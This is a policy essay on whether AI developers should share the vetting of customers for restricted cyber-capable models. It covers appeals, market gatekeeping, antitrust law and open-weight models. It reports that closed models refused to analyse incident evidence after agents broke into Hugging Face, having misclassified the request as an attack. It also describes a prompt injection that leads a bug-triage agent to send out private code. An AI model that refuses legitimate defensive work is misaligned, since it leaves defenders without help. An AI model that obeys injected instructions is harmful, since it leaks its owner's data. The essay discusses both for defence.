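Applicants have little recourse when a developer makes a mistake. Anthropic lets a rejected applicant reapply after seven days, but its help page describes no appeal to a different reviewer. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, several people describe losing access to Daybreak Blue in August without explanation. One had received a welcome email a day earlier. These are anecdotes, and the users may have been among those OpenAI cut off after it found a fault in its verification process. But people who depend on the model for work need a quick way to get such mistakes corrected.

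A shared body could publish its criteria, give reasons for refusals and have a second person review disputed cases. One objection is that criminals could also read the criteria and learn from each refusal which forgery had failed. That is a good reason to keep fraud checks secret, but the body could still publish which kinds of organisation qualify and which accreditations it accepts. Comcast authors writing for Aspen Digital make a similar distinction when they call for visible rules without releasing sensitive technical details.

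Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could each publish full criteria and offer appeals next month without sharing their vetting, which weakens this argument. A shared body would help by making it harder for any of them to drop these commitments later, but they don't need to wait for one before making them.

### The power to pick winners

Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. In June, Axios reported that they now also compete on access to models, and that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A vendor with the model can find flaws that a rival without it will miss, and can advertise this advantage.

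The developers also have a conflict of interest. Anthropic sells Claude Security, Google sells CodeMender, and OpenAI has a security plugin for Codex, so each vets some companies that compete with its own products. This can cause problems even if all three act in good faith. The Comcast paper points out that an excluded company can only guess whether the reason was "risk, relevance, or relationships", and calls the result "de facto market gatekeeping".

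Customers of the excluded companies also lose. One argument for shared vetting is that no single developer knows all the software that power grids, banks and phone networks run on, so a developer that chooses participants alone may leave out whole sectors. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) adds that a closed model makes defence depend on the vendor's private decisions about who gets access, and that outsiders can't reproduce the results.

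But a shared decision would put one body in charge of access instead of three. Competition already limits the developers' power a little, since OpenAI answered Glasswing with a much wider programme. A single body would face no such pressure, and large incumbents would have a strong incentive to lobby it. If the developers published shared criteria but made separate decisions, some of that competition would remain. Favouritism would also be easier to spot, because a rejected firm could compare its case with the published criteria.

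### One mistake that opens every model

One security objection to shared vetting is that a thief or fraudster who got past it would gain access to Claude, GPT and Gemini at once. IAPS notes that restricted programmes are already attractive targets, and that their security depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner. A shared issuer would be an additional, more valuable target.

A stolen login is a different problem from a mistaken approval, though, because developers can share vetting without sharing logins. If each developer still issues its own keys, a thief who copies a firm's Anthropic key cannot use it to access OpenAI's tools. A firm that signs in to all its services through one company system already has a single point of failure, which shared vetting would not change.

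Shared vetting could reduce some mistaken approvals. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of approving a particular criminal, and a shared body would be no better.

| | Three separate decisions | One shared decision |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal gets at least one developer's models | 27.1% | 10% |
| Criminal gets all three developers' models | 0.1% | 10% |

The figure in the first row is higher when the companies decide separately because the criminal has three chances to be approved. If one strong model is enough for an attack, the first row matters more, and a shared decision is safer. If the models find very different flaws, the second row matters too.

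The calculation assumes that the three developers make unrelated mistakes. A good forgery might fool all of them, which would bring the figures for separate decisions closer to 10%. The calculation also leaves out honest firms. If each decision carries a 10% chance of wrongful refusal, an honest applicant has a 0.1% chance of being refused all three models under separate decisions and a 10% chance under a shared one. That seems to me the more serious drawback, and it would make an appeal process, which is already desirable, essential.

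### Applicants who look for the easiest issuer

If several bodies could issue the approval, a weak applicant would go to the least demanding one. The web had a similar problem with the certificates that prove a site is genuine. In 2011 an intruder used a Dutch issuer, DigiNotar, to create a false certificate for Google's sites, and browsers accepted it because they trusted DigiNotar as much as any other issuer. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

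Existing rules already allow some of this shopping around, since Anthropic accepts a single CVE credit in place of a CREST accreditation. Developers can limit the damage by treating different proofs differently, inspecting issuers and removing any whose customers cause unusual trouble. This takes continuing work, and a developer that never checks a sample of an issuer's cases would encourage more shopping around.

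### One approval for unequal models

Vetting that is adequate for one model may be too lax for another, which is presumably why OpenAI vets firms separately for GPT-6 Cyber. Shared vetting would need either several levels of approval or one standard strict enough for the most dangerous model, and that single standard would shut many defenders out of the less dangerous ones.

The fact that some models are more dangerous than others is a weak argument against shared checks. A firm's accreditation is equally valid whichever model the firm wants to use. The developer of a more dangerous model has reason to demand more evidence, or more recent evidence, but it can do so after someone else has confirmed the basics.

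### Who answers for misuse

A developer that accepts another body's check still has to explain itself if the customer uses its model to attack a hospital. Journalists and regulators will ask why the model helped, and victims may sue the developer along with the attacker. Approval by a body such as CREST might show that the developer took reasonable care, but it is unlikely to end the questions or the lawsuits. Invidem's owners likewise still had to answer for customers that Invidem had checked.

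A developer that does its own vetting also faces this risk. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its identity and use checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that OpenAI combines them with other safeguards. Shared vetting should therefore be compared with developers' own imperfect checks, and an experienced accreditor may well be better than a developer at judging a testing firm.

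Contracts could divide the cost. An issuer could promise to compensate developers for losses caused by its careless checks, and buy insurance to cover that promise. But the insurance would not cover the damage from a failed power grid, so developers would still bear the largest losses. Congress or another legislature could protect developers from liability if they rely in good faith on an approved issuer. That would make sharing more attractive but give developers less reason to choose good issuers, so the protection should lapse when a developer ignores warning signs.

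### Exclusion lists and the law

A shared list of expelled customers would help the companies remove abusers faster, and they already cooperate on a related problem. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that they were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on their models' outputs without permission.

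According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Meserole, the director of the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that members had discussed how to identify distillation but, because of antitrust concerns, not how to counter it. The Forum's published categories for information sharing do not include expelled customers.

The lawyers' worry has a basis, because courts applying antitrust law are suspicious of agreements among competitors not to deal with someone. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the US Supreme Court ruled against the exchange, which had ordered its members to cut their direct phone lines to a Texas securities dealer without giving him reasons or a hearing. The court clarified in 1985 that the lack of a hearing does not by itself make an exclusion illegal. Even so, a vetting body would be in a better legal position if it gave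 reasons and heard appeals.

American companies have also had less guidance since late 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026. ProMarket suggests asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, which makes enforcement much less likely without ruling it out. Just Security objects that such reviews often take months. That delay is a serious problem for researchers who need to warn each other about a jailbreak today, but much less of one for a permanent vetting scheme, which would take months to design anyway. Even with a letter, a company rejected by the scheme could still sue.

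The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives firmer protection. Under the Act, exchanging certain cybersecurity information for cybersecurity purposes does not break antitrust law. It probably covers technical signs that someone has stolen an account but, according to Just Security, not the newer risks from AI. The Act may also lapse soon. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that a stopgap keeps its liability protections in place only until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035.

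A bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would extend similar protection to AI. It covers six kinds of risk, including help with offensive cyber weapons and certain serious threats to critical infrastructure. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address such a risk, and the Justice Department could still go to court to stop harmful conduct. The bill would probably protect a warning that a customer was using Claude to build ransomware, but probably not a general blacklist of firms that had broken some contract term. People who helped develop the proposal wrote the Just Security article, so they are not neutral about the need for it, but their account of the companies' caution matches Meserole's.

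Defamation is a smaller risk, and the developers can mostly control it. American and English law generally protect a good-faith warning to people with a shared interest in it, but the sender can lose that protection by acting maliciously or telling too many others. Writing "We ended this firm's access on 3 November under rule 4" is much safer than writing "This firm is run by criminals", and it gives the other developers enough to start their own investigation.

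### Rules that need changing every month

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May 2026 and plans to remove it from the API on 1 February 2027, less than nine months later. A committee that took a year to agree on rules for it would finish after the model had been removed. The tier rules change just as fast. If a shared body had to approve each change, a developer that discovered a new danger might have to wait for its competitors' consent.

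This is a strong argument against putting model settings or detailed tier rules into a standard, but it hardly applies to sharing company registrations, identity checks or accreditations, which rarely change from month to month. The standard could also let any developer add a stricter rule immediately and explain it later. As developers did so, their requirements would drift apart again, so someone would have to merge the additions into the common rules every few months.

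### What admission leaves out

Even if developers shared vetting perfectly, they could still admit customers who use the models dangerously. Kale (2026), in *The waitlist is not the control*, argues that a vendor's approval does not make a company ready, and that businesses need their own guardrails.

An honest software company might use an AI agent to sort bug reports from strangers. If the agent can also read the company's private code and send messages over the internet, an attacker could hide instructions in a report that trick it into sending the code out. Meserole calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta", and suggests that for riskier uses no single agent should have all three. The company could let one agent read the reports without access to the code, and give another the code but no internet connection, though this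 would make the agents less useful.

Whether a company does this is unrelated to its passport checks or its CREST certificate. The existing programmes ask about some customer-side controls, mainly those covering stolen accounts and staff access. OpenAI leaves it to users to stay within their approved scope. Meserole also notes that failures in the model and the harness are hard to predict, but that fixed limits on the surrounding environment and tools can contain the damage. A network filter is one such limit.

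Shared tools could help even without shared vetting. *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that in August the Open Secure AI Alliance released guidelines, called SAFE, and open tools for securing AI agents. A vetting body could ask applicants to demonstrate that they have such controls, not just declare it.

An admitted customer may still be unable to act on what it finds. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares restricted access to a quarantine, which gains time but does not cure the disease. A hospital has to test a patch without shutting down its wards, and it needs staff who can supervise the new tool. The paper calls for governments to fund engineers who work alongside defenders such as hospitals, and it cites a US programme that is spending more than $40 million on automated tools for finding and patching flaws in hospital equipment.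 If money is limited, I suspect hospitals would gain more from this kind of support than from a better admissions system.

### Open-weight models

Why build an elaborate gate if attackers can soon download something nearly as good? The evidence that they can is fairly strong:

| Source | Estimated lag | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | Open and closed models on cyber tasks |
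| Meserole, June 2026 | 4 to 6 months | Foreign and American models in general |
| Ee and Kraprayoon, June 2026 | About 8 months | Open models and the frontier, from past trends |

The institute's figure is the most relevant because it measures cyber skills. By that figure, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, between August and November 2026. These dates are only a rough expectation, because the institute is cautious about the most recent jumps. Once such a model is released, no vetting body can revoke access to it. Microsoft concedes in an open letter in favour of open weights (2026) that modified versions of released models are hard to trace or reverse.

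The Open Secure AI Alliance argues that closed models can fail defenders when defenders most need help. According to Cybersecurity Dive, closed models refused to analyse the evidence after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, because they misclassified the request as an attack. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open model it could run on its own servers. Defense One (2026) reports that the alliance treats the incident as proof that defenders need AI they can inspect, adapt and run themselves.

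The incident supports part of that claim. Defense Access and Daybreak Blue both now cover incident response, so a company approved in advance might have got its answers from a closed model. If so, the incident is an argument for quicker and wider vetting. But approval would not have let Hugging Face keep the evidence on its own machines, and no company can wait two days for a review while an intruder is in its network. Keeping an open model ready for emergencies seems sensible whatever happens to the access programmes.

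The alliance does not want to abolish closed models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) quotes Nvidia's view that the world needs both, and NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* accepts that open models carry real risks and proposes safeguards, evaluation and rules against misuse. Each side's arguments match its commercial interests. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by selling access to theirs. noze's *Open Secure AI Alliance* notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the alliance but that two of them signed a letter supporting open weights, so absence from the alliance doesn't show that a company opposes open models.

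A short lead over open models makes it less valuable to restrict any particular model but more valuable to give defenders access quickly. If developers keep releasing stronger restricted models, a shared vetting record could speed a firm's admission to each one, long after the first has lost its lead. If open models caught up completely, vetting would no longer be needed.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* also raises the possibility that some model weights might one day go only to verified users for approved purposes. A shared vetting body could then serve open-weight developers too. But a single dishonest recipient could publish the weights, so vetting would have to be far stricter than for an online service that the developer can switch off.

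### Who could run shared vetting

| | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forum | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already exchange warnings there | Competitors would be judging customers together |
| Independent body | Sells no models and could hear appeals | Has no money, staff or record yet |
| Accreditor | Already knows how to assess testing firms | Earns its income from the firms it assesses |
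| Government | Knows about secret threats and can change the law | May act for political reasons or shut out foreigners |

The Frontier Model Forum could start shared vetting soonest. Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels than build new institutions, because trusted relationships save time. But the Forum has six large members and no startups, and it would raise the antitrust problem most directly if those members jointly decided which security companies could buy their products. The Forum is better suited to sharing urgent warnings about stolen accounts. A planned information-sharing centre for AI, which ProMarket mentions, might eventually share such warnings among a wider group.

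An accreditor such as CREST is the natural choice to check penetration-testing firms. It would be poorly suited to assessing volunteer maintainers or water utilities, so other bodies would have to check those. Applicants pay for their own assessment, which is a familiar weakness of auditing, but spot checks by the AI developers would help.

Governments have the best information about foreign intelligence services and front companies, and only they can grant legal protection. The Federation of American Scientists' plan for testing models, in which outside assessors advise and officials decide, could also be used to vet customers. The June export controls, which few in the industry had seen coming according to Computer Weekly, show the danger of a government-run vetting system, because one order could cut off every developer's customers at once. A British or Japanese testing firm would have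 good reason to want another way to get access.

The independent body that Anthropic suggested in April would be best placed to publish criteria and hear appeals, because it would have no product to protect. It would need money from several sources, and seats for small firms and maintainers as well as for banks and cloud companies. The Comcast paper instead proposes that existing forums, such as NIST or the councils that represent each infrastructure sector, bring the parties together. That could save a year or two of setting up, but volunteers rarely sit on such councils.

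I would therefore split the work. Accreditors and identity services would check facts, an independent body would write the criteria and hear complaints about those checks, and the developers would still decide whom to admit. Governments would set the legal limits and take part only in the most dangerous cases. This is more complicated than giving all the work to a single office, but a mistake or a political decision in one place would do less damage.

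### Disagreements that data could settle

Several of these disputes continue mainly because the developers have not released figures they probably have.

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| How much work is duplicated? | Reviewers' and applicants' hours for each step, from firms that applied to all three programmes |
| Do small applicants fare worse? | Approval rates and waiting times by size, country and type of applicant |
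| Do the developers make the same mistakes? | A trial in which all three vet the same volunteers, including some planted fakes |
| Do abusers move between programmes? | A neutral party's comparison of the three lists of expelled customers |
| How long does the gate hold? | Regular tests of open models on the ranges that restricted models have beaten |
| Does access make anyone safer? | Flaws that approved customers fixed, compared with similar organisations still waiting |

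The trial with planted fakes would be the most useful. If one forged application got past all three developers, separate vetting would offer less protection than it appears to. If each developer caught different fakes, that would be a good reason to keep the decisions separate. A hundred volunteers would be enough to reveal a large difference, but not a rare failure.

Data can't settle how many honest testers it is acceptable to turn away to stop one criminal, or whether a private company should be free to refuse a qualified customer without giving a reason. A power grid operator and the owner of a three-person testing firm could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree on both questions.
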